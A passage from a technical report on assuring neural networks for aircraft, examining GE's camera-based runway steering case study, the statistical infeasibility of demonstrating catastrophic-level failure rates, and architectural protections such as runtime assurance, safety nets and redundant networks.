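The difference in speed matters even more for steering. If the network misses a heading error of 5°, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second drifts sideways at 0.44 metres per second and takes 23 seconds to drift 10 metres. An aircraft landing at 35 metres per second drifts that far in 3.3 seconds. With one image per second, the taxiing aircraft gets about 23 chances to correct the mistake and the landing aircraft gets three, so good results at taxiing speed are weak evidence of how well the network will steer during landing.

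Images like these would not support a claim that the data represent real landing conditions, even on the one runway they show.

### The failure conditions and their requirements

GE's engineers looked for failure conditions at three levels so that they could trace an error from a network up to the aircraft. The table lists the conditions they found and which of their requirements addresses each one.

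| Level | Failure condition | Effect | Requirement against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely | None |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely | Warning when the three inputs disagree |
| Perception subsystems | No correction data from any of the three | The flight management system may be unable to work out the alignment | None |
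| Perception subsystems | Dangerously misleading data from the three combined | The flight management system may follow a wrong path | Varied training data; warning when the three inputs disagree |
| Network | Robustness failure, for example when noise, tilt or stretching distorts an image | Wrong correction data | Varied training data |
| Network | Unfamiliar input, for example after a change to the sensor | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no output | None |

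Suppose rain distorts the right-wing image in a way the training data did not include. The network gives a wrong position, which makes the combined data misleading, and the flight management system steers the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. Paul and colleagues say that their list of failure conditions only illustrates the method and that others exist.

The engineers rate all four conditions above the network level as catastrophic. This is convincing for incorrect steering, because even an alert pilot would have only a few seconds to notice it and react. It is less convincing for a complete loss of steering with a pilot aboard, because the pilot might notice at once and take over with the pedals. GE's worksheet should justify each rating, but for both whole-system conditions it only restates the effect. The machine-readable version also lists the two network conditions as catastrophic.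 If one network's mistake could destroy the aircraft, the design would break the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures. More likely, the engineers copied the rating from the level above.

Two of their four requirements describe the basic task. The subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing, and the network must do so whenever it receives a filtered image.

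These two requirements leave out the aircraft's position. A network could satisfy them by correctly reporting a heading of zero while the aircraft rolled along the grass beside the runway. They also set no tolerance, so testers have no basis for rejecting an answer that is 20° wrong. And they cover the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, although the system starts working at touchdown and all the training images were taken on the ground.

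Other researchers have written better requirements, which specify what the aircraft must do, so a simulation or a proof can check them. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates position and heading from a wing camera. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* sets out two properties to prove: the aircraft never leaves the runway, and the controller guides it towards the centre.

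GE's third requirement is that developers must add training data to cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output under the foreseeable operating conditions. For example, they might add tilted or blurred copies of the images. The word "known" weakens the requirement, because developers who have never thought of wet lenses can meet it without including images taken through one. GE does not mention any added variations in the data it used, so its own network probably does not comply.

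The fourth requirement applies to the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. GE doesn't define disagreement or give the length of a cycle. Ten cycles would last a third of a second at 30 images per second, but ten seconds at one image per second, in which an aircraft at 35 metres per second could cover up to 350 metres. The requirement also doesn't cover what happens after the announcement. In the second scenario nobody is there to hear it, and the autopilot has no instruction on whether to brake, hold its heading or rely on one of the cameras.

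Paul and colleagues call the training-data requirement "notional" and leave its quality out of their study, which makes the case very thin. By contrast, the battery monitor and its power supply, whose failure would be minor, had 49 requirements in total.

### What the harder function changed

The battery arguments needed three main changes, the first of which concerns what counts as a failure. Nobody expects a neural network to be right every time, so one that misjudges a new image may still be working as its developers intended. A conventional hazard assessment covers parts that stop working or do something they should not, so it could miss this kind of error.

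For the runway system, GE's engineers decided to treat any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition itself. Failure conditions now include ordinary wrong outputs, whether they come from rain, biased training data or no identifiable cause. This change is the most useful one because it stops developers from dismissing a dangerous output as normal statistical error.

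It also makes one of the arguments' hardest premises more manageable. The argument for Innocuity, the property that nothing beyond the requirements does unacceptable harm, depends on the safety assessment having identified every failure condition. Engineers could never list every cause of a wrong answer, but if they define failure by its effect, the network can fail in only a few ways: it can give no answer, a late answer or a wrong one. The difficult task is then to catch these failures rather than predict their causes.

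The second change is to the image processing. If an engineer trains a network on images made with the brightest-pixel rule and a camera update replaces that rule with an ordinary average, the painted lines fade and the earlier test results no longer apply. GE's engineers therefore assume that all processing before the network is identical in development, final testing and flight, and they leave its verification to conventional methods.

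EASA and the draft industry standard instead put the processing in the same constituent as the model. Their boundary is safer here, because separate tests of the camera unit and the network would not show whether 128 pixels are enough at night.

The third change is that the revised Innocuity argument can include requirements on the downstream component, which receives the network's output. In 2023, the network component's own requirements had to guard against every failure condition. But if a network gives a wrong answer for a normal-looking image, its subsystem cannot detect the error, because it relies only on what was learned from the training data. GE's engineers therefore added two more cameras and networks so that the flight management system could compare the answers. They describe this as a simple example and say that other protections are possible.

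A developer can now show Innocuity by showing only that suitable downstream requirements exist. Conventional verification covers whether the flight management system meets them. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the claim about the network depends on work that another team or company may do later. This approach also gives no protection when the networks agree on the same wrong answer.

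At Level A, GE's engineers restore the premises about training data that they left out at Level D. The revised Intent argument requires that the development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples. Correctness requires tests of both the finished model and the version installed on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Those tests need qualification data that the developers have not seen, since developers who know the final test can tune the network to pass it. No qualification data exist yet. The 26,396 test images do not qualify because GE counts testing during development as part of development.

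Paul and colleagues also require developers to argue for all three properties in the same context, so a developer cannot show Intent for landings at any airport and then show Correctness on a single runway. Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and the regulator to agree on the operating conditions, each at their own level of detail. For example, a customer might ask for night landings in rain, which the AI engineers would have to translate into ranges of brightness, blur and water on the lens.

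### The missing evidence and the open questions

GE's engineers encoded the hazards, design and requirements for their database so that it could assemble a safety case once evidence is available, but they did not gather the evidence to complete any of the three arguments. The encoded material also needs checking, because the input filter has the same identifier as the network and the requirements have no links to the hazards they are meant to address. Without those links, a search for unprotected hazards would not work.

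GE also does not estimate how often the networks, or the system as a whole, would fail. Mean squared errors cannot show whether a design is close to the failure-rate target for a catastrophic failure condition.

Paul and colleagues end with five open questions:

- How can engineers define an abnormal input when the inputs are as complex as images, so that they can design an effective filter?
- How can they put a failure probability on a model, as they do for a conventional sensor?
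- Can the arguments take in some explanation of how a model works?
- How can they efficiently test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions?
- What are reliable ways to detect a model's failures during operation?

Three of these questions must be answered before the arguments can be completed. The battery monitor's filter could check whether a voltage was within range, but a similar check would not catch an abnormal image. Every pixel in an 8 by 16 image lies between 0 and 1, and the processing fixes the average at 0.5, so even a picture of a car park would pass. Without a better definition of an abnormal image, developers cannot show that the filter does its job. Correctness also requires representative qualification data, and Innocuity relies on the flight management system to detect wrong answers. Explanations of the model are less urgent because the arguments don't depend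 on them, though they might have revealed the weak spot between the centreline dashes sooner.

The question about probability matters just as much for the aircraft around the network, and the night results show why it is hard to answer. Going by the test results, the average loss of GE's network would be about 4.5 for an airline that makes a tenth of its landings at night and about 13 for a cargo operator that makes four-fifths of its landings at night, with the same software in the same type of aircraft.

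## How much evidence each level demands and what carries over

Engineers can estimate how often a conventional sensor fails by running many copies and counting the failures. The same method gives the minimum testing that could support each probability target for a learned function. That much testing is practical for the less strict targets but impossible for the strictest, and regulators have not settled what should make up the difference. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence a learned component needs but leaves open how much is enough at each level of criticality.

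### The failure-free hours behind each target

Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of *p* per flight hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*pT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, engineers need a test so long that a function failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

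This is the reasoning used earlier for the held-out battery cells, with hours in place of cells.

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying without a break | 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

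The fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes in the earlier example flies 50 million hours over its lifetime. That is enough to test the hazardous target but only a sixtieth of what is needed to test the catastrophic target, and passengers would be aboard throughout.

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 ÷ *p* to about 4.7 ÷ *p*. In practice the developers would want to correct the error, and because retraining can change every weight in a network, strictly they would have to start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* about ordinary programs, where a repair may change only a few lines. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

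The calculation also depends on the failure rate staying constant, on somebody noticing every failure, and on the test hours resembling service, which is the hardest condition to meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Engineers who test a system for 300,000 hours on dry runways therefore can't assume it will be as reliable on wet ones.

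### Counting images instead of hours

A camera system gives many answers an hour, but counting images instead of hours doesn't shorten the testing it needs. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their example, a system processes 10 inputs per second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. It processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so the limit for each input is 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Counting each input as a test raises the number of tests completed and the number required by the same factor, so the required hours stay the same.

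They allow one exception, for functions that operate rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they estimate that testing would take over a million years for a function that receives 10 inputs per second, but 16 days for one that receives one input per month.

Runway alignment partly fits this exception because it operates only during the landing roll. Suppose that flights last two hours and each landing roll takes 30 seconds. A target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is then 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, which requires 1.5 billion failure-free landings. That is 12.5 million hours of images, which 10,000 computers running a simulator at normal speed could process in 52 days. Engineers could therefore run enough landings, but they would still have to show that the simulated landings differ from one another and resemble real ones, because 1.5 billion runs along one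 simulated runway would mostly show how the system performs in that simulator.

Images from the same landing are not independent tests either. At 10 images per second, one landing roll gives 300 pictures of the same paint in the same light. Suppose a network is wrong on one image in 1,000. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that any given ten images in a row are all wrong is 10⁻³⁰, and a controller that averages over a second will hardly react to a single wrong image. If the errors cluster, perhaps because of a wet lens, a network with the same error rate could be wrong throughout one landing in every 1,000 and crash the aircraft.

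Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, face this problem with a monitor in a driverless car. They count each decision as one test, but only within a narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban driving by day within one range of speeds. Even then, they say successive decisions are only approximately independent at best. For a runway system, it is therefore safer to count each landing as one test than to count each image.

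### Why conventional software is excused from the number

Repairing faults as tests reveal them does not get developers to 10⁻⁹ either. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli extended a similar trend for another program and estimated that the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

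Aviation regulators stopped asking developers to demonstrate a failure probability for software and instead have them show that they followed a rigorous process. Littlewood and Strigini quote the airborne software guidance of the time, which says that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. They objected that regulators seemed to want a very low failure probability but accepted a method that could not demonstrate it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, prefer the practice of Britain's nuclear regulator, which asks for both a good process and independent evidence that includes statistical testing. They concede that the systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets.

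The excuse is still easier to defend for conventional software than for a neural network. A correct program never fails, and developers can check each line against its requirement. More rigour is therefore a good reason to expect fewer errors, even if nobody can say how many.

A network that must estimate the aircraft's position to within a metre on 99.9% of images can meet that requirement and still be wrong on one image in 1,000. The specification allows these errors, so they can occur even when the developers have made no mistake and a reviewer has no fault to find. If safety analysts left the network out of their failure calculations, as they do with conventional software, they would be ignoring expected errors. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, expects better processes to produce better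 learned components but does not accept process as the only evidence.

### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) calls for the numerical bounds on generalisation described earlier. The simplest kind depends on how many different networks the training could have produced. If there are *N* of them and the developers train on *m* independent examples, then with 95% confidence

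error rate on new inputs ≤ error rate in training + √((ln *N* + ln 20) ÷ 2*m*).

GE's runway network has 2,256 weights by the earlier count. At 32 bits per weight, *N* = 2⁷²¹⁹² and ln *N* is about 50,000. With 179,327 training images, the square root is 0.37, so even if the network made no mistakes in training, the bound would allow an error rate of up to 37% on new images. For a network with 25 million weights and the same images, the square root is about 39, or 3,900%, which is useless as a bound because no error rate can exceed 100%.

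In the two-year MLEAP project for EASA, Airbus Protect and two partners studied better bounds. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) reports that they tested several of them on collision avoidance, the transcription of air traffic control speech, and the detection of damage in pictures of aircraft. They obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights give better scores to networks that generalise worse.

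LM-04 therefore looks achievable for networks like a battery monitor or Collins's cruise-altitude network, but not for most image networks. GE's image network might be small enough, but only because its images are first shrunk to 128 pixels.

The error rate may also be far too high even when the bound on it is precise. The project aimed for 95% accuracy in damage detection and a 10% word error rate in transcription, which is reasonable for those tasks but far short of what a catastrophic failure condition requires. The bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, which for GE's network is one simulated runway.

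### Proof on small networks

Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem where engineers can use it. Collision avoidance is the most favourable case, because the right answers already exist in a table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center compared their networks with such a table at every point of a grid of possible encounters. Where a network was wrong, they stored the point in a smaller table, which the system checks before using the network. Their recommended networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and the combined system for 100%.

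That claim requires no failure-free hours, because every case on the grid was checked. Encounters between grid points need a further argument. The tables were also simplified, and those for the full collision avoidance systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

Nothing similar is possible for a runway camera. If each of GE's 128 pixels can take 256 shades, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, far too many to check one by one. Engineers can usually prove only local properties of such a network, as EASA's project also found. For instance, they might show that changing every pixel of a particular image by up to 0.01 never moves the estimated position by more than half a metre.

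Proofs like that are worth having because such small changes pushed Julian and colleagues' simulated aircraft off course. But each proof covers only one image and its close neighbours, and a wet lens can change pixels by far more than 0.01. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Engineers still have to show that the description matches the real aircraft.

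### Starting from prior confidence

Assessors usually start with some information, such as that a function worked well elsewhere or that its developers are careful. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results, but the usual method requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. This method could allow experience from low stages to count as numerical evidence at high ones.

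In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a maker of driverless cars needs 275 million miles without a death to show, by the 3 ÷ *p* rule, that its cars are at least as safe as the average American driver. If it has good reason to be 90% confident beforehand that they are 100 times safer than that driver, it needs only 69 million such miles.

The saving can be worked out from the worst case that fits this belief, which is a 90% chance that the rate is *p* ÷ 100 and a 10% chance that it is barely above *p*. After *T* miles without a death, the confidence that the cars meet the target is

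0.9e^(−*pT*/100) ÷ (0.9e^(−*pT*/100) + 0.1e^(−*pT*)).

This reaches 95% when *pT* is about 0.75, a quarter of the usual 3.

For a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same reasoning reduces 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which is still 15 times the life of the 1,000-aeroplane fleet. The assessor would also have to be 90% confident before any testing that the rate was no more than 10⁻¹¹. An assessor who was already 95% confident of that would need no testing. At this level the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior belief, and a good record with battery monitors cannot justify a belief that strong.

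The method is more useful for modest claims about the near future. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, without prior information, a system that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst case for an assessor who does have prior information. By their formula, an assessor who was 90% confident that a system had practically no dangerous faults, and then saw 10,000 flights without a failure, could put the chance of another 10,000 failure-free flights at 97.4% or more.

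Bishop and colleagues propose using such estimates to decide how fast a fleet may grow. That would suit a function whose failure is a nuisance, but where a failure can destroy the aircraft, a risk of up to 2.6% over 10,000 two-hour flights is more than 1,000 times the target.

These calculations are also sensitive to the data. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence between failures can change the results significantly. In 2026, they examined records that count failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms. Assessors who try to compensate for the missing detail by being cautious can still be dangerously optimistic.

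### What moves up from a low stage

The outline of an assurance argument carries over well to higher autonomy and hazard levels. GE's engineers adapted theirs from the battery monitor to the runway system with three main changes, which is far less work than starting again, but they still need new evidence for every premise.

Much of data management carries over too. A company that has learned to label its data, control versions and keep its final test set away from the developers can do the same with images. Methods for judging whether data are complete carry over less well. EASA's project got helpful results for tables of numbers and images, but not for speech. None of the methods it tried measured completeness or representativeness directly, so experts had to interpret the output.

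People carry over best of all. The engineers and officials who agreed on the evidence for Collins's network will probably spot weak evidence for the next one sooner. It is easy to make too much of a track record, though. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is

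(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Three successes give 80%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. This estimate is generous because it treats all the projects as equally similar. Success here also means that the product reached its reliability target, which nobody can observe for the highest targets.

In-service records carry over to a higher level if the function stays the same. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative methods that let an old record support a system in a new setting if evidence suggests failures are no more likely there. A manufacturer could try to argue this for a runway-perception network that first flew as a display and later steers the same type of aircraft, but it could not use a battery monitor's record to support a camera. Neogi also warns of "criticality creep", where a system gradually takes on more critical work than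 its original assurance covered.

Dataset coverage has to be established from scratch. GE's rule about gaps worked for the battery because each network had a single quantity to cover, whereas the developers of the runway sign classifier had 1,296 combinations of conditions for their images. Adding ten more conditions, such as rain on the lens or worn paint, with three settings each would raise that to more than 76 million. Abnormal inputs also have to be redefined, because images have no equivalent of a voltage range. A failure rate applies to one function in one environment, so it does not transfer.

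### Whether success at low stages counts for much

Success with harmless functions provides very little evidence about functions whose failure would be catastrophic, which is an objection to the staged approach. To demonstrate the minor target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, a function must run for 3,000 hours without failing. A network that fails once in 10,000 hours has a 74% chance of doing so, yet it is 100,000 times too unreliable for a catastrophic failure condition. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software methods in general, that experiments at moderate reliability can disprove a method but never show that it works for the most reliable systems.

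Supporters can reply that the low stages are meant to show when a method is wrong, because a mistake there does little harm. GE's battery work, for example, exposed unrepresentative data at no risk to anyone. A handful of projects can catch common faults of this kind. If a weakness in a company's process affects one project in five, five projects have a 67% chance of revealing it, but they would almost certainly not reveal one that affects one project in 1,000.

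Because the objection is right about failure rates, no one should treat a series of Level D approvals as evidence that a network is ready for Level A. The reply is correct about process faults, but only for steps that developers actually carry out, and the developers of GE's battery monitor did not support the two premises about training data.

A better low stage would combine mild consequences with the inputs and the full evidence that the critical function will need. For example, a manufacturer could run a runway network on ordinary flights, disconnected from the steering, and compare its estimates with an accurate record of the aircraft's position. With 1,000 aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year in two-hour flights, the manufacturer would have data from 15 million landings after ten years. If none showed a dangerous error and nobody had changed the weights, that would support a rate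 of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per landing, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. This matches the hazardous target but is 100 times short of the catastrophic one. The data would also include few images from far off the centreline, where accuracy would matter most, because human pilots would be steering.

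## Using system architecture to limit reliance on the network

If testing cannot show that a network fails rarely enough, designers can try to make the aircraft's safety depend less on it. They put the network into a high-consequence function early, rather than working up to it level by level, and surround it with conventionally assured parts that limit the harm it can do. These parts must detect problems while there is still time to deal with them.

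### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The main aviation guidance on it is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though parts of it may suit crewed ones. In an invented design for steering on a runway, its five parts would work like this:

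1. The complex function does the normal work. Here it consists of the network and the controller that turns its estimates into steering commands.
2. An input manager checks the data that the other parts use. It rejects impossible values and compares sources, for example to see whether a change in position fits the measured speed.
3. A safety monitor compares the network's output, the aircraft's movement, or both with a threshold.
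4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor sets a switch so that steering commands come from a recovery function instead of the network.
5. The recovery function does something simple and safe, such as holding the runway's compass heading while braking. Once the aircraft is back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the network.

The US Air Force already has a system like this on its F-16s, where the pilot is the complex function. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and hands back control once the flight path is clear of terrain. Because the autopilot can step in, nobody has to prove that the pilot will never become disoriented.

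Runtime assurance also makes it easier to retrain a network after approval. ASTM wants designers to be able to upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification, because the parts that guarantee safety stay the same. It warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### Acting in time

ASTM distinguishes the monitor's threshold from the bounds that the aircraft must never cross. If it crosses them, the whole architecture has failed, so the threshold must be far enough inside them to allow for everything that happens between the first sign of trouble and the end of the recovery.

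Suppose the bound is 10 metres from the centreline, and the network misses a heading error of 5° at 35 metres per second. The aircraft drifts sideways at about 3 metres per second. If detection and switching take one second, it drifts 3 metres before the backup has any effect. If the backup then takes two seconds to bring the sideways speed steadily down to zero, the aircraft drifts another 3 metres. The threshold can be no more than

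10 − 3 − 3 = 4 metres.

If the monitor receives a new position only once a second, the aircraft may drift a further 3 metres before the monitor reacts, so the threshold drops to 1 metre. A network that normally lets the aircraft wander a metre from the centreline would then keep triggering the backup. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the network and the backup, but a tight threshold makes both harder.

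### Where the protection applies

The arrangement protects the aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls this overlap coverage and allows designers to use the system only within it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must fill any gap in coverage with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there.

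In GE's runway system, the flight management system acts as a monitor by comparing the three networks' outputs. ASTM allows a capable pilot to be the recovery function. In the scenario with no human, there is no recovery function, so by this definition the coverage is zero however good the monitor is.

The FAA has also sponsored research on this approach. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses runtime assurance together with contingency management, which is planning how the aircraft will respond when something goes wrong. It concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance and certification, including better ways to manage model uncertainty. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

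This view is more cautious than ASTM's, which expects its practice to provide a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify. ASTM published the practice only two months into the FAA project, yet the project still called for new standards, which suggests that runtime assurance alone has not solved the certification problem.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A safety net is a table of corrections for a network's known mistakes. The one in the previous section made a collision avoidance system correct at every point checked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports the overhead of safety nets for two such systems, one that gives horizontal advice, such as turning left, and one that gives vertical advice, such as climbing. Each system uses a set of small networks. In operation, the software rounds an encounter to the nearest point before looking for a correction.

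| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored in the safety net (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 megabytes | 1.4 megabytes |
| Memory for the stored points | 1.5 megabytes | 221 megabytes |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
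| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The systems are fast enough, because they need to give only one answer per second. The saving in memory is less certain. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes that a real collision avoidance system would need, but their systems are heavily simplified. A plain table that stores the right advisory at each point in one byte would give the same answers and take up about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36 for the vertical one, less in both cases than the safety net that would replace it.

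Safety nets should save memory at full scale. The researchers estimate that each part of a full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points, instead of 53,792. If the networks were wrong equally often at that scale, the stored points would take about 2 gigabytes in the researchers' proposed compact format, compared with 48 gigabytes for a plain table. But 2 gigabytes is about four times the memory of GE's latest flight management computers.

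Rounding also weakens the guarantee. The horizontal system has points for encounters 40 and 60 seconds away but none in between, so an encounter 49 seconds away gets the advisory for 40. The original tables interpolate between points instead. An earlier safety net from 2021 had proofs for the regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time remaining.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that this design does not lower the level of assurance the network needs. At any moment only the network or the table provides the answer, so each must meet the full requirements of the function. The safety net instead helps engineers show that the system meets that level, because they have checked every answer it can give. This requires a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for runway images.

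### What three networks add

Where engineers cannot list a network's mistakes in advance, they can install several networks and compare them. Suppose each of three networks gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong on the same landing is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹.

That would meet the target for a catastrophic failure condition, which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing for two-hour flights. But some causes, such as worn paint or glare, can affect all three networks at once. If a share *β* of each network's errors has a common cause of this kind, the probability becomes

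0.001*β* + (0.001 × (1 − *β*))³.

| Share of errors with a common cause | All three networks wrong, per landing | At least two networks wrong, per landing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

If one error in 100 has a common cause, all three networks fail together 10,000 times as often as predicted by the calculation that assumes independent errors. Adding a fourth or fifth network would hardly help, because the first term of the formula would stay the same.

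That term stays below 10⁻⁹ only if no more than one error in a million has a common cause. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million errors, none of them shared. A network that errs on one landing in 1,000 would need 3 billion landings to make that many, so redundancy does not avoid the testing problem unless engineers have another reason to believe the errors are independent.

Engineers can reduce common causes of failure by making the networks different, as the developers of the runway sign classifier did by using separate designs, teams and simulators. This helps with errors that come from training, but much less with a sign covered in snow, which looks blank to both networks. GE's three cameras view the runway from different places, but they all depend on the same painted line in the same light.

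### Which errors the runway alarm misses

The runway system that Paul and colleagues describe raises an alarm only when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres left of the centreline. The table gives each network's estimate in metres to the left. GE does not specify how the flight management system chooses between outputs, so the assumption here is that it follows any two that agree.

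| Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | No | The system uses the correct position |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No | The system ignores the one correct network |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | The system treats the aircraft as centred |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | After ten cycles | No two outputs agree |

The alarm works when the errors are scattered, but not when two or three networks make the same mistake. If 1% of errors have a common cause that produces the same wrong position in every network, the system would accept a dangerous position without warning on one landing in 100,000, which is 5,000 times the target for catastrophic failures. Even scattered errors could go unnoticed if two outputs happened to agree once in every ten cycles, because each agreement would restart the count.

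A stricter rule could raise the alarm whenever any one output differed from the others. This would catch the error in the second row, but the alarm would also sound on about three landings in 1,000, usually when two good networks remained. The rule would still miss the error in the third row, which only a different source of information could reveal. The flight management system receives data from other sensors, but none of GE's four requirements calls for comparing that data with the networks' outputs.

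### Whether architecture can lower a network's level

ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets designers assign lower assurance levels to some parts of a system if the parts are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a simple monitor at Level A cuts off the output of a complex function at Level C when that output is wrong. The standard also allows a main function at Level A with an independent backup at Level C. If the main function is a neural network, designers could reverse those levels, assigning Level C to the network and Level A to the conventional backup.

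Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a backup. For a function at Level A, Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for giving the network a lower level:

- The network must still meet at least Level C, and designers can claim the reduction only once. If a separate steering system has already lowered the runway system from A to C, a monitor inside the runway system cannot lower its network to D.
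- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may make the monitor fail.

They think engineers could meet the last condition by keeping the parts separate, but doubt that a learned function can meet the first two.

For the runway system, a reduction to Level C would make a large practical difference because it would bring the network within the limits of the draft industry standard. However, the Level C objectives that are poorly suited to neural networks would still apply.

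Developing the monitor to Level A doesn't ensure that it will catch enough of the network's errors. Level A work gives good reason to believe that the monitor meets its requirements, but those requirements may describe a check that misses many errors. The process doesn't measure what share the monitor catches. If the network is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000, the monitor can miss no more than two in a million of those errors to meet the catastrophic target.

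EASA is stricter about reductions, but it is not entirely clear how its position applies to a network with an independent monitor. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". This may mean that being a small part of a system does not by itself justify a reduction, which would leave room for one based on independence. If it means that no surrounding design can lower the network's level, EASA's current exclusion of Levels A and B rules out using a network for any function whose failure would be catastrophic, however good the monitor is.

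ARP4754's approach makes sense when the monitor checks a limit that engineers can define and measure, such as height above terrain. Refusing any reduction there would discourage designers from adding a monitor that makes the aircraft safer. EASA's caution is justified for a camera network because the reduction depends on a monitor that nobody yet knows how to build. A fair rule would tie the reduction to evidence of how many of the network's errors the monitor catches, and to a backup that can take over in time.

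### Why perception is harder to protect

The F-16's monitor can compare the aircraft's flight path with the terrain without any information about how the pilot reached a decision. A monitor for a network that locates runways needs the runway's position, which the network was meant to provide.

One way around this is to detect unfamiliar images. Fenn and colleagues note that many such detectors are themselves learned, so they need the same kind of assurance as the network they protect. They also cannot catch an image that looks ordinary but still produces a wrong answer. In GE's design, the input filter receives the same shrunken image as the network, so if shrinking has removed the centreline, the filter cannot detect it either.

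An independent sensor could instead check for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. For example, a light sensor could switch the runway network off at night. Such a check is simple enough to assure by conventional methods, but it covers only the weaknesses that engineers have already found.

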